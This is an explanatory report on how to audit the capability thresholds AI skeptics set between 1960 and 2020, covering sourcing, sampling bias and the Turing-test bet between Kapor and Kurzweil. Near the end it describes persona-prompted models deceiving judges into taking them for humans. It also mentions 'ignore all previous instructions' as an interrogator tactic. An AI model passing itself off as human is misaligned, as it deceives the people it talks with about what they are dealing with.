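# Auditing the capability thresholds that AI skeptics set between 1960 and 2020

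## What a threshold claim says and what its crossing shows

A threshold claim is a statement that artificial intelligence (AI) is not real, or does not matter, until a machine can do some named thing. Examples include beating every human at chess, translating as well as a professional, and passing the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine has to hold a typed conversation so well that a judge takes it for a person. In this report, a skeptic is anyone who set such a threshold. Many skeptics were AI researchers who doubted the methods or the boasts of their day, and the word does not imply that they were right or wrong. Machines have since done a good many of the named things, so one can now check the old claims as one would check old forecasts. The first step is to establish what the claims meant, because a machine's success at a task settles less than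 either side tends to assume.

Paul Armer, who worked on computing at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wanted claims that people could check. A bibliography that Ptak (2011) reproduces dates his paper, *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines*, to 30 September 1960 and lists a second printing in the magazine *Datamation* in March 1963. Armer complained that critics kept raising the lower bound of intelligence, the least a machine must do to count as intelligent, so that it always lay above what machines could do at the time. He asked for clearly defined tasks to serve as milestones. Putting a task in writing prevents critics from quietly replacing it with a harder one and enthusiasts from passing off an easier one as the same task.

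### The parts of a claim

Even when the task is written down, it is only one part of a threshold claim. An invented example is "No computer will translate a novel as well as a professional in this century, and until one does, machine translation is a parlor trick." The task is translating a novel. The standard of performance is a professional's work, though the speaker doesn't specify whether the professional is good or average, or who will judge. The expectation about time is "not in this century". The consequence is that machine translation would stop being a parlor trick.

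Skeptics often left one or two of these parts unstated. Programs could play legal chess decades before any of them could beat the world champion, so "play chess" and "play chess better than anyone" are two thresholds with very different dates. Some tasks, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, need no added standard because a proof is either valid or invalid, but "translate well" needs much more detail.

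The expected timing varies most. Some skeptics wrote "never", some wrote "not for decades", and some gave no date. A threshold counts as crossed once a machine has done the named thing under a stated rule. Strictly speaking, a skeptic who gave no date made no forecast, so an early crossing cannot prove that skeptic wrong. Readers usually supply a date anyway, which is reasonable because few people set as a test something they expect to see next year. An auditor should label that date as a guess about what the skeptic thought.

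Consequences come in two broad kinds. A skeptic may promise to describe the machine differently, by calling it "intelligent" or granting that it "understands", or may predict a change in the world, such as translators losing their work or the economy growing faster.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The task in a threshold claim can be a necessary condition for real AI or a sufficient one, and people often confuse the two. A necessary condition is one that a machine must meet to count as real AI. "A machine that cannot learn from experience is not intelligent" states a necessary condition, and someone can accept it without having to call a spam filter intelligent just because it learns. A sufficient condition is one that would by itself show that AI is real. Douglas Hofstadter came close to stating one in 1979, when he expected that any program able to beat everyone at chess would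 have general intelligence.

Now write R for "AI is real" and X for the named thing. "Not R until X" has the logical form

if not X, then not R,

which is the same as "if R, then X". It makes X necessary for R. Once a machine does X, the condition "not X" is false, and the statement places no further limit on R, which may be true or false. A skeptic who said that AI would not be real until a machine beat the chess champion, and who says on the morning after the match that AI is still not real, has contradicted nothing.

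In ordinary speech, "until" implies more than a necessary condition. Someone who tells a roofer "I won't pay until you finish" has more or less promised to pay afterwards, and the roofer would feel cheated to learn that finishing was merely necessary. So it is understandable that some listeners hear "AI isn't real until it can do X" as a promise to concede once AI can do X. Sometimes the surrounding text makes that promise clear. Where it doesn't, the auditor can rely only on the weaker claim that X is necessary.

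Even on the weaker reading, a crossing tests any expectation attached to the threshold. "Never" fails the first time a machine does X, and "not for decades" fails if a machine does it in six years. The crossing also removes a reason for doubting AI, since the skeptic can no longer cite machines' inability to do X. A skeptic who had other reasons still has them, but one who relied on X alone has to find a new reason or drop the conclusion.

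To stay consistent after the crossing, a skeptic who held X to be sufficient must either accept that AI is real or admit that X was never enough to show it.

### The AI effect

Armer complained about people who repeatedly took the second way out. They stop counting a task as intelligent once a machine can do it, a habit now called the AI effect. Turing described something similar in a 1948 report, quoted in Gonçalves (2025), *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*. Turing wrote that whether we regard an object's behavior as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the object itself. Two people might disagree about the same machine, and the one who saw no intelligence in it "would have found out the rules of its behaviour".

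Five years later John Meszar (1953), who directed the development of telephone switching systems at Bell Laboratories, proposed the habit as a policy. He described several small jobs that people did in their heads and machines did with relays. An operator tests a line, finds it busy and refuses the call. A clerk works out the charge for a call that began at 58.6 minutes past two and ended at 25.8 minutes past three. The first five minutes cost three message units and each further two minutes, or part of them, cost one, with about six seconds free, so the charge is fifteen units. Most people would say that the operator and the clerk had done some thinking, but automatic exchanges and accounting machines did the same jobs.

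Meszar saw that he had to either admit that machines think or stop counting such work as thinking, and he chose the second. He suggested that the most flexible concept was that "any mental process which can be adequately reproduced by automatic systems is not thinking". He listed as advantages that the rule did not require anyone to define thinking, was easy to apply, and left room for future machines, which he expected to forecast the weather and translate languages.

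Armer quoted this definition. Meszar's rule makes "no machine thinks" true by definition, so no experiment can test it. The statement is a convention about a word rather than a threshold claim, because it names no task that a machine could do to satisfy it. Meszar was open about this, and he wanted readers to accept that switching systems could do much of what brains do. He also made one claim that events can test. He wrote that inventing, speculating and philosophizing were "real thinking" because nobody could formulate rigorous rules for them, and most people could not conceive of mechanizing them.

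Armer also quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that people call a performance intelligent only until they understand it. Turing had made the same observation. Somebody can, in principle, describe any working program step by step, and on this view the description, more than anything about the machine, removes the impression of intelligence.

Later statements mostly restate the complaint. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve simple problems, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks said "every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical", a line that appears in Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002). The best-known version is from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. In *CV*, a page on his website, he gives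 his actual words, from about 1970, as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Most people misquote him as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet.

The misquotation blurs a useful distinction between claims about minds and claims about what gets labeled AI. Tesler's own wording is about minds, and his point is that people who define humanity by its intelligence have a motive to deny intelligence to anything else, including animals. The popular wording is about the label on a field of engineering. Prospect gave the example of handwriting recognition, which people decided had never been AI once it became a useful product. AI researchers had reason to resent losing credit for their successes in this way, but the relabeling is little evidence about whether reading handwriting takes intelligence.

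### When the test was poor

Skeptics reply, with good reason, that a crossing can reveal a fault in the test. Chollet (2019) made this case most fully in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. We can soundly infer that a person who plays chess at a high level is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess. The player must have learned it using a general ability that could have been applied to many other skills. A chess program's developers can instead build in knowledge or supply unlimited training data, and so give it as much skill as they like at that one task. Chollet argued that the complaint about the AI effect mistakes the intelligence of the program's developers for a property of the program. He concluded that skill at a single task does not demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn new skills across a broad range.

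Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, makes the reply more exact. How far a crossing should raise anyone's confidence that AI is real depends on the ratio

P(X | R) / P(X | not R),

the probability of the feat if AI is real, divided by its probability if AI is not. Suppose that before the match a skeptic put these at 0.9 and 0.05. The ratio is 18, and chess looks like an excellent test. Afterwards the skeptic learns that the program won by searching millions of positions a second and can do nothing else, and decides that the 0.05 should have been 0.8. The ratio drops to about 1.1, and the win shows almost nothing about R. There is nothing dishonest in this. It does mean, though, that the skeptic had badly misjudged how much a machine could do without intelligence, and the mistake belongs on the record even if the new opinion of chess is correct.

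The meaning can also shift for reasons other than winning an argument. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) describes the same change in how people judge one another. Calculating machines led people to stop counting arithmetic as intelligence and made it less common in intelligence tests, though people still value a correct sum. The psychologists who write these tests have no obvious stake in whether machines think.

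McCorduck's chorus is made up of many people, and a group can seem to move the goalposts when different members speak at different times. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) tells the usual story, in which chess was considered a good measure of intelligence until engines beat the masters by "mindlessly" exploring possible moves, after which people largely abandoned it. But Gonçalves reports that two of Turing's critics, Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi, had already objected in 1949 that chess was an unimpressive test because it was bound by rules. They wanted mastery of language, and Turing, who had been content with chess as a first test, designed his conversation test partly in response. Anyone who already held their view when a computer beat the world champion had not moved the goalposts. An auditor therefore has to follow each person's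 claims separately, and should give more weight to an objection made before the crossing than to one made just after it.

The reply is harder to defend for language than for chess. Klowden and Tao judge that large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, have effectively passed the Turing test. Gonçalves asks who would have claimed, before machines managed it, that learning and using language require no intelligence. Some skeptics can answer him by pointing to their earlier objections. Chollet, for example, dismissed the Turing test in 2019 because it relies on human judges who have no clear definition of what they are measuring. A skeptic who treated conversation as the mark of a mind, then lost interest in it once chatbots could converse, has no such record. Klowden and Tao offer a replacement test, the ability to explain and defend the creative process behind a new proof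 or artwork, but they also ask whether the goalposts would have to move again if machines managed that too.

### What an audit asks

Auditing each claim means checking whether a machine has crossed the threshold, how fast it did so, and whether the stated consequence followed. A machine may do the named thing far sooner than the skeptic expected without the consequence following, which is roughly what happened with Hofstadter's expectation about chess. That outcome is evidence that the skeptic misjudged the timing and chose a poor test, but it does not prove the enthusiast's claim that AI is real.

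Once auditors have a rule for what counts as crossing a threshold, they can usually use dates to determine how quickly it was crossed. The predicted consequence is harder to check. If a skeptic wrote that good machine translation would put translators out of work, an auditor can count translators. But there may be nothing to count if the skeptic wrote that such a machine would really understand, and then the auditor can only record what the skeptic said after the crossing.

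## Finding the claims and checking their wording

That checking is worth little if the auditor picked the claims knowing how they turned out. Everyone who follows AI knows that a computer beat the world chess champion, so the people who doubted it come to mind more easily than those who doubted something machines still cannot do. To avoid this bias, the auditor writes down the period, the places to search and the rules for admitting a claim before looking up any outcome. The auditor then traces each candidate to its original text and copies out the exact words, the date, the page and enough of the surrounding passage to show what the author was arguing. The auditor also logs each rejected candidate and the reason, so that a reader who dislikes the rules can apply different ones.

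Old papers often have more than one date, which makes it harder to decide which ones fall between 1960 and 2020. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem who worked on machine translation, argued in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) that it was unreasonable to aim for translation that was both fully automatic and high quality. But he had already put a "demonstration of the non-feasibility" of such translation in an appendix to a report (Bar-Hillel, 1959). According to MacTutor's *Ida Rhodes on Automatic Translation of Languages*, a journal received in March 1959 a paper on the analysis of Russian by Rhodes, another early researcher in the field, and published it in November 1961. It appeared with her comment that it no longer represented her latest treatment of the problem.

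A sensible rule is to date a claim by the version the auditor quotes, if the author issued that version as a current view, and to note any earlier version so that others can count from that date instead. Under this rule, the audit includes Bar-Hillel's argument, with a note about the 1959 version. The auditor records Rhodes's comment next to anything taken from her paper.

The search should include complete runs of a few magazines, for years chosen in advance. An essay in The Public Interest described an "enormous outpouring" of articles and books on minds and machines over a decade or two, and the lines that people still quote are a tiny part of it. Reading complete runs will turn up pieces that hardly anyone now cites, such as Science News' *Electronic Computers Are Not “Think” Machines* (1961). Searching for the names of known skeptics will miss them.

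### Tests for admitting a claim

The task has to be something that people can watch a machine do or fail to do. Bar-Hillel's task, fully automatic high-quality translation, meets this requirement. Somebody can give a machine a text and ask professional translators to judge the unedited output. "High quality" needs a definition, but an auditor can write one.

Mortimer Taube's best-known argument fails this test. Taube, a librarian with a doctorate in philosophy, attacked the idea of machine intelligence in *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines* (1961). Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher for the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, writes in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) that Taube held machine intelligence to be incompatible with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The theorem states that any consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic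 has true statements that it cannot prove. Taube also argued that translation requires intuition, because the elements of two languages do not match one to one, and that computers cannot have intuition.

If a machine translated a difficult novel and bilingual readers admired the result, Taube could answer that the machine had intuition after all, that this book had not required any, or that the machine had not really translated it. An auditor cannot tell from his argument which answer he would have had to give. The part about Gödel is even harder to score because it names no task. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, noticed the same gap in the philosopher J. R. Lucas's 1961 Gödel argument, which puts no limit on what intelligent machines can do. Krajewski (1988), in *Did Gödel prove that we are not machines?*, thought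 that the theorem implied very little about restrictions on computer practice.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend extracting a weaker, testable prediction from such arguments. They extract "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs" from Lucas's argument. That may help a forecaster, but an auditor who scored it would be scoring a sentence Lucas never wrote. Extracted predictions belong in a separate list, if they are included at all.

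In fairness to Taube, rejecting one of his arguments does not refute his whole book, and Muehlhauser found the first four chapters so unpersuasive that he stopped reading. *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI* (Bardi, 2024) stresses that Taube himself accused AI researchers of making untestable claims. Taube wrote that science becomes "indistinguishable from superstition" when scientists accept explanations merely because they could be true. His complaint was reasonable, and it also applies to his own argument about intuition.

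A candidate also fails if its author doesn't tie the task to whether AI is real or important. Hofstadter's 1979 remark about chess passes because he expected a program that could beat everyone to have general intelligence. Claude Shannon's 1963 remark about translation fails and goes in the log. He wrote that first-rate machine translation would apparently need "some primitive notion, at least, of the meaning" of the text, and that this step might take some time, but he did not say that AI would be unreal or unimportant until machines translated well. Muehlhauser quotes the passage as part of a view that looks reasonable in hindsight. Bar-Hillel's claim is a closer case because he drew a conclusion about what machine translation researchers should aim at, which is narrower than a conclusion about AI. The auditor can admit the claim with that narrower consequence written beside it.

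Lastly, the statement must predate the machine's success. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote about computer chess in a 1965 report for RAND, decades before a program beat the world champion, so that report qualifies. Armstrong and colleagues disregard his later statement that he had never called AI achievements impossible, warning that people unconsciously edit their memories and come to believe they predicted correctly. A remark that comes too late for one threshold can still be in time for another. If someone said after the chess match that the board game go was the real test, that remark is a usable claim about go but not about chess.

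### Why the auditor needs the original text

Paraphrase tends to drop qualifications. Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that Bar-Hillel had given up "all hope that any machine" could make an acceptable translation of a real work of literature. When Bar-Hillel (1954) discussed translating a novel, he specified a machine less complex than a person. Whether or not Time was working from that article, the two wordings would get different scores. One good translation by any machine would refute Time's version, but a defender of Bar-Hillel's could question whether the machine was less complex than a person. The 1954 remark predates the period covered here, but an audit that relied on paraphrases like Time's would count too many thresholds as crossed.

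Even an accurate quotation can mislead without the passage around it. Writers on AI often cite Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, for a 1960 prediction that machines would within twenty years be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser went back to the text and found that Simon had gone on to say people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser concluded that it was not clear Simon meant human-level AI.

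Reprints can give a claim the wrong date. Adler (2008), *The Challenge to the Computer*, carries the date of a newsletter that reprinted it, but Mortimer Adler died in 2001. The text looks like a promising candidate because he defines his terms first and excludes fully programmed computers from the discussion. However, an auditor who used the 2008 date would make any later crossing of his threshold look much too quick.

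The most instructive doubtful quotation is one attributed to an optimist, Marvin Minsky. In November 1970, Life magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would be at genius level.

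Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser collected the evidence from several histories of AI. Daniel Crevier writes that Minsky vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print, and McCorduck reports that he wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the heads of the robot project, told McCorduck that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context, and that Darrach had described demonstrations he never saw. Darrach also made obvious errors, such as calling Turing "Ronald" and misspelling Shakey, the robot's name.

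This is strong but not conclusive evidence against the quotation. Minsky had written in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation, so the optimism was in character. In the 1997 interview he recalled having agreed with a colleague's estimate of four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing it dates from 1981. Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal.

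The original article in *Life* settles what was printed, which later copies have changed. *Life* printed that the machine "will begin to educate itself", but Muehlhauser's transcription has "will be able to educate itself". Online, *This week in The History of AI* repeats the prediction and calls the robot "Shakey the Dog". The *Life* article doesn't prove that Minsky spoke the words, because it is a journalist's report of a conversation. An auditor should enter the quotation as attributed and disputed, leave it out of the count and use the 1967 sentence, which Minsky published under his own name. Reporters' quotations from skeptics should be treated the same way, because a reporter who sharpened "not soon" into "never" would make the skeptic's mistake look worse than it was.

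### Which claims a search turns up

A list of accurately copied claims can still be a poor sample. Muehlhauser examined 65 published forecasts of human-level AI and found that about 70% came from three groups. The earliest AI scientists made 5, all before 1971. A close-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, many of them on the same mailing lists, made 18. Another 23 came from people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. These groups account for 46 forecasts, but Muehlhauser also lists 29 "other" forecasts, which would make the total 75. One of his figures must be wrong; changing 29 to 19 would bring the total to 65.

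The people who compiled the collection drew on sources close to them. They were contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. The institute had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky participated heavily in one of the mailing lists. Muehlhauser found several more forecasts in his own reading. He thought people from other communities, such as machine learning researchers, might have assembled a fairly different set.

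The bias in a collection of threshold claims depends on whom the collector knows. People who expect rapid progress like to share stories about skeptics whom machines proved wrong, so a search among them will probably find too many crossed thresholds. Skeptics keep track of what machines still can't do, so a search among them would find too few. Either sample is less informative than its size suggests. Kruel asked 23 people roughly the same questions within a short time, and Muehlhauser remarks that it is tempting to treat the result as a survey.

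Fame pushes the crossing rate up. When a machine does something new, journalists have a reason to dig out whoever said that it couldn't, and no such occasion arises for a threshold that is still standing. Suppose that skeptics made twenty claims in all. Machines crossed ten of them after twenty years each, and the other ten have stood open for fifty years. The crossing rate is the number of crossings divided by the total years for which the claims stood open:

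10 / (200 + 500) = 1.4% a year.

A collector who finds all ten crossed claims but only five of the open ones calculates a rate of 10 / (200 + 250), or 2.2% a year. That rate is more than 50% too high, even if every quotation is accurate.

Cautious people are missing for a different reason. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications do not mention the speed of progress, and he suspects that researchers who doubted rapid progress had less motive to write about it than optimists did. A 1961 panel discussion gives an idea of what is missing. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories, had described the limits of current programs, and Minsky replied with bets, including one that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Pierce asked, adding that he did not know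 what was going to happen. Pierce was plainly a skeptic, but in that exchange he named nothing that an auditor could score.

Because people like Pierce are absent, the surviving claims come disproportionately from those who were willing to write "never", which makes skeptics as a group look rasher than they were. Their absence probably also raises the crossing rate, though bold people don't necessarily choose easier tasks.

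Requiring an observable task probably raises the measured rate at which thresholds are met, because a task clear enough to score is also clear enough for engineers to aim at. As a rough check, the auditor can take every claim that the log lists as rejected for vagueness, count it as unmet since it was made, and see how far the rate falls.

### Checking the collector

A second coder who is blind to the outcomes can show whether knowing them affected the collector's choices. The collector gives this coder every candidate claim, admitted or rejected, in random order and without the author's name or anything written later. The coder then applies the same written rules. Coders already know that computers can play chess, so it helps to replace "chess" with "task A" when they judge whether the author tied the task to AI being real. They need the real words to judge whether a task is observable,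 and the best substitute for blindness in that case is a coder who knows little about AI.

Suppose machines have since crossed the thresholds in fifty candidate claims, and another fifty are still open. If the collector admitted 45 of the crossed and 25 of the open ones, while the blind coder admitted 35 of each, knowing the outcomes probably influenced the collector's choices. The same comparison can detect bias in how the collector interprets wording. If the collector reads claims leniently when a machine has nearly met them and strictly when it has not, disagreements with the blind coder will correlate with the outcomes.

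Hiding the author's name also matters. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that an assessor who already knows it should imagine that the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber wrote the prediction, and see whether the verdict changes. They also had nine volunteers assess the predictions for 2009 in a 1999 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Across 531 assessments, the volunteers called 42% of the predictions true or weakly true. An assessment that Kurzweil had commissioned rated 127 out of 147, or 86%, as correct. The volunteers' list divided the book into 172 statements instead, but that difference can hardly explain the whole gap.

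The second person also has to search for claims, starting from different places and without seeing the collector's list, because blind coding cannot reveal claims that the collector missed. Say the collector finds 40 claims, the second searcher finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The collector found 12 of the second searcher's 30, or 40%, which suggests a total of about 40 / 0.4 = 100. The true number is probably higher, because famous quotations tend to turn up in both searches and increase the overlap. If machines have crossed a larger share of the 12 claims that both people found than of the 46 that only one found, then crossed thresholds tend to be more famous, and the crossing rate from either list alone is too high.

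## Writing a rule for when a threshold counts as crossed

Even an accurate and unbiased list of claims doesn't settle which machines would satisfy them. "Pass the Turing test" can mean fooling a few strangers for five minutes, or withstanding hours of questions from people determined to expose the machine, and machines may do the first many years before the second. The auditor therefore has to turn each claim into a rule precise enough that someone else applying it to the same evidence would reach the same verdict.

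### What the rule must settle

The invented claim that no machine will ever transcribe speech as well as a person doesn't specify the task, which could be a prepared lecture or four people arguing in a noisy bar. The comparison group matters just as much, since a court stenographer makes far fewer mistakes than someone chosen at random. The rule should also state conditions, such as whether the machine may replay the recording and how much its engineers may help it. The pass mark should be a number, such as no more errors per hundred words than the stenographer makes, over at least fifty recordings. The judge should have no stake in the result and should count the errors without knowing who or what produced each transcript.

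The rule must also specify which date counts. For a claim that machines "never" will or "cannot" do something, the right date is the first public demonstration, because one success refutes the claim. For a claim about matching a professional, it is when machines first perform reliably, since clients pay professionals largely for reliability. For a claim about jobs or the economy, it is when the technology is widely used, which may be much later because of cost or the law.

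Few skeptics specified all this, so the auditor writes a strict version of the rule and a lenient one, based on the most and least demanding interpretations the skeptic could plausibly have meant. For example, a machine that can recognize only the word "yes" would not meet even the lenient version of a threshold for transcription. If a machine has met the strict version, the threshold is crossed on any fair reading. If it has met only the lenient version, the auditor reports both results.

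People who bet tend to write good rules because a vague one could cost them money. The terms of a *growth bet* (2026) between the economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill specify the exact price index for adjusting the payment and where to find it. The day after the first proposal, the two were discussing a clause about rebounds from recession, evidently so that a recovery would not be counted as a boom.

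### Kapor's bet with Kurzweil

Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet Ray Kurzweil in 2002 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and $20,000 will go to a charity of the winner's choice. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), which sets out the terms, treats a computer as having demonstrated human-level intelligence if judges cannot reliably tell it from a human. The claim falls within the audit because these terms make passing the test sufficient for human-level intelligence.

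Kapor gave his reasons in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002). He could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, since those depend on recalling facts. But he argued that a conversation can turn to anything in human experience, and computers have no bodies, senses or feelings. Kurzweil expected machines to learn from scanned books. Kapor answered that most of what people know from experience is tacit, meaning nobody has put it into words, so the books would not contain it. Without human experiences, he wrote, a computer could not fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it".

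In his *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002), Kurzweil called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling argument, but he thought machines would also learn by dealing with people directly and by watching them online. He agreed that the test would be hard. A made-up life story is harder to defend than a real one, so a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass as human. Both men expected a demanding test, so the natural reading of their bet is a strict one.

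A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat, in person or through a designee, and those two members choose the third. The committee picks three judges and three human foils, the people who compete with the machine. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text message for two hours, for a total of 24 hours of interviews per trial. The foils and the machine try to seem as human as possible, and any of them may invent a life story. The rules define "Human" to exclude anyone who enhances their intelligence with an external computer, so a judge presumably could not ask a chatbot for help.

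To pass, the machine must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the machine's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two foils. Here is an invented result:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil A | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
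| Foil B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Foil C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If each judge calls the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, Judges 1 and 2 mistake Foil C for the machine, and only Judge 3 is right. The machine's median equals Foil B's and beats Foil C's, so it passes.

Even these careful terms leave a gap. A session consists of at least three trials, but the general rules don't specify how many of them the machine must pass. Say that it has a one-in-three chance of fooling any given judge, independently of the others. Its chance of fooling at least two of the three is

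3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) + (1/3)³ = 7/27,

or about 26%. It would then meet this half of the pass mark in at least one of three trials 59% of the time, but in all three only 2% of the time. The committee has the power to settle the matter in its detailed rules, and it should do so before it sees any results.

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a session under these rules, nor of a concession or a settlement.

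### Shorter and easier tests

Turing (1950) set a different pass mark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He began with a game in which an interrogator must tell a man from a woman through typed answers while the man tries to mislead. He then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's better-known figures, five minutes and 70%, come from a separate forecast for about the year 2000. He expected that by then an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

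The organizers of a 2014 event at the Royal Society in London turned Turing's forecast into a pass mark of 30%. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 33% of the judges, and the University of Reading announced that the chatbot had passed the Turing test. Its persona gave the judges a reason to excuse poor English and gaps in knowledge. Kurzweil stood to gain from an early pass, but he rejected this one and posted a transcript to show why. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims.

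A persona had also helped a much earlier program, PARRY, which imitated a paranoid patient in the early 1970s. Its makers tested whether judges could tell it from a real patient. An auditor who accepted such a narrow role could date the crossing to the 1970s, but few skeptics who mentioned the Turing test can have meant a test that narrow.

Large language models did much better. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public online test in which the best version of OpenAI's GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games and human participants passed in 66%. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had people talk for five minutes to a partner who was either a human or a machine. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real humans to be human 67% of the time. The 54% result crosses a threshold set at half of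 the verdicts but falls short of one set at the rate for real humans.

Their next study had each interrogator talk to a person and a machine side by side and pick the human. Jones and Bergen released the five-minute results in 2025, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a longer test. The participants, who took turns as interrogator and witness, were 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid volunteers. The researchers analyzed 1,023 games. When GPT-4.5 was prompted to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture, interrogators picked it over the real human in 73% of its games. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, given the same persona, in 56% of its games, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%.

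Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, which makes a small study easier to pass than a large one. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 32 of 76 games against Prolific participants, or 42%, and the shortfall was not statistically significant. With four times as many games, the same win rate would have been significantly below 50%. This problem does not affect the 73% result with the persona, which is significantly above 50%. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA to check that interrogators could detect a weak machine.

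In the longer test, another 205 Prolific participants played 396 games of fifteen minutes each. GPT-5 with the persona won 59% and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more to future work. Kurzweil said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022 that he didn't think a test of about fifteen minutes would be enough, so the objection that fifteen minutes is too short predates this test.

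Later studies varied the test's setting more than its length. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed a three-party test in Finland, but asks whether it would also pass in other social worlds. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests on six tasks, including conversation and image captioning. They used 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges, so a rule now has to specify whether the judge must be human.

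### Coding the Turing test

With these trials in hand, the auditor can fill in both versions of the rule.

| Part of the rule | Lenient version | Strict version (the bet's terms) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Seem human in a short text chat | Seem human in a long text chat |
| Comparison group | Students or online volunteers | Three foils whom the committee picks |
| Conditions | Five minutes, shared with one human | Two hours with each candidate |
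| Pass mark | Interrogators pick the machine at least half the time | The machine fools two of three judges and ranks level with or above two of three foils |
| Judge | Lay participants | Three people whom the committee picks |
| Date that counts | First public report | A formal session before the end of 2029 |
| Result | Crossed in 2025, after 23 years | Open after more than 24 years |

The strict column should carry more weight for Kapor's claim because he agreed to those terms in writing. The lenient column is more useful for skeptics who mentioned the Turing test without specifying terms.

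The five-minute study leaves Kapor's bet open but bears on his reasons. He expected questions about human experience to expose a machine. Jones and Bergen found that such questions were among the least effective, perhaps because models train on many descriptions of what it is like to be in love or to feel the wind on one's face. Much of what Kapor thought nobody wrote down seems to have been written down, at least well enough for a short chat. But the interrogators were not the determined experts Kapor had in mind. Few of them typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, the tactics associated with the highest accuracy, but a judge with two hours would have time to try both.

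### Why a capable machine might not win the bet

Kurzweil can win only if someone enters a machine. Companies generally train their chatbots to admit to being AI, and Jones and Bergen note that a model with no prompt would fail for that trivial reason. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones said in Dolan (2026), *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. A company has little to gain from training a model to pose as human for two hours, and it may fear the publicity. Whoever calls a session before the final one in 2029 must also find the money for it. A willing sponsor could avoid relying on the companies by having an engineer retrain a model with downloadable weights, such as LLaMa. But if no machine passes in time, Kapor wins, even if nobody entered a suitable one. An auditor should record a win for that reason separately, since Kapor's argument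 was about what machines cannot do.

This helps explain why forecasting sites have given the bet different odds. Barnett (2020) posted the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* on Metaculus, which pools people's forecasts. It stood at 85% in October 2025, with 525 forecasters. Manifold's play-money market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, stood at 60% in July 2025. It pays out for Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he won, so its traders had to allow for the chance that no session would take place. If 85% were the chance of a good enough machine arriving in time, 60% would imply a chance of about 71% (0.60 / 0.85) that a session and a favorable ruling would follow.

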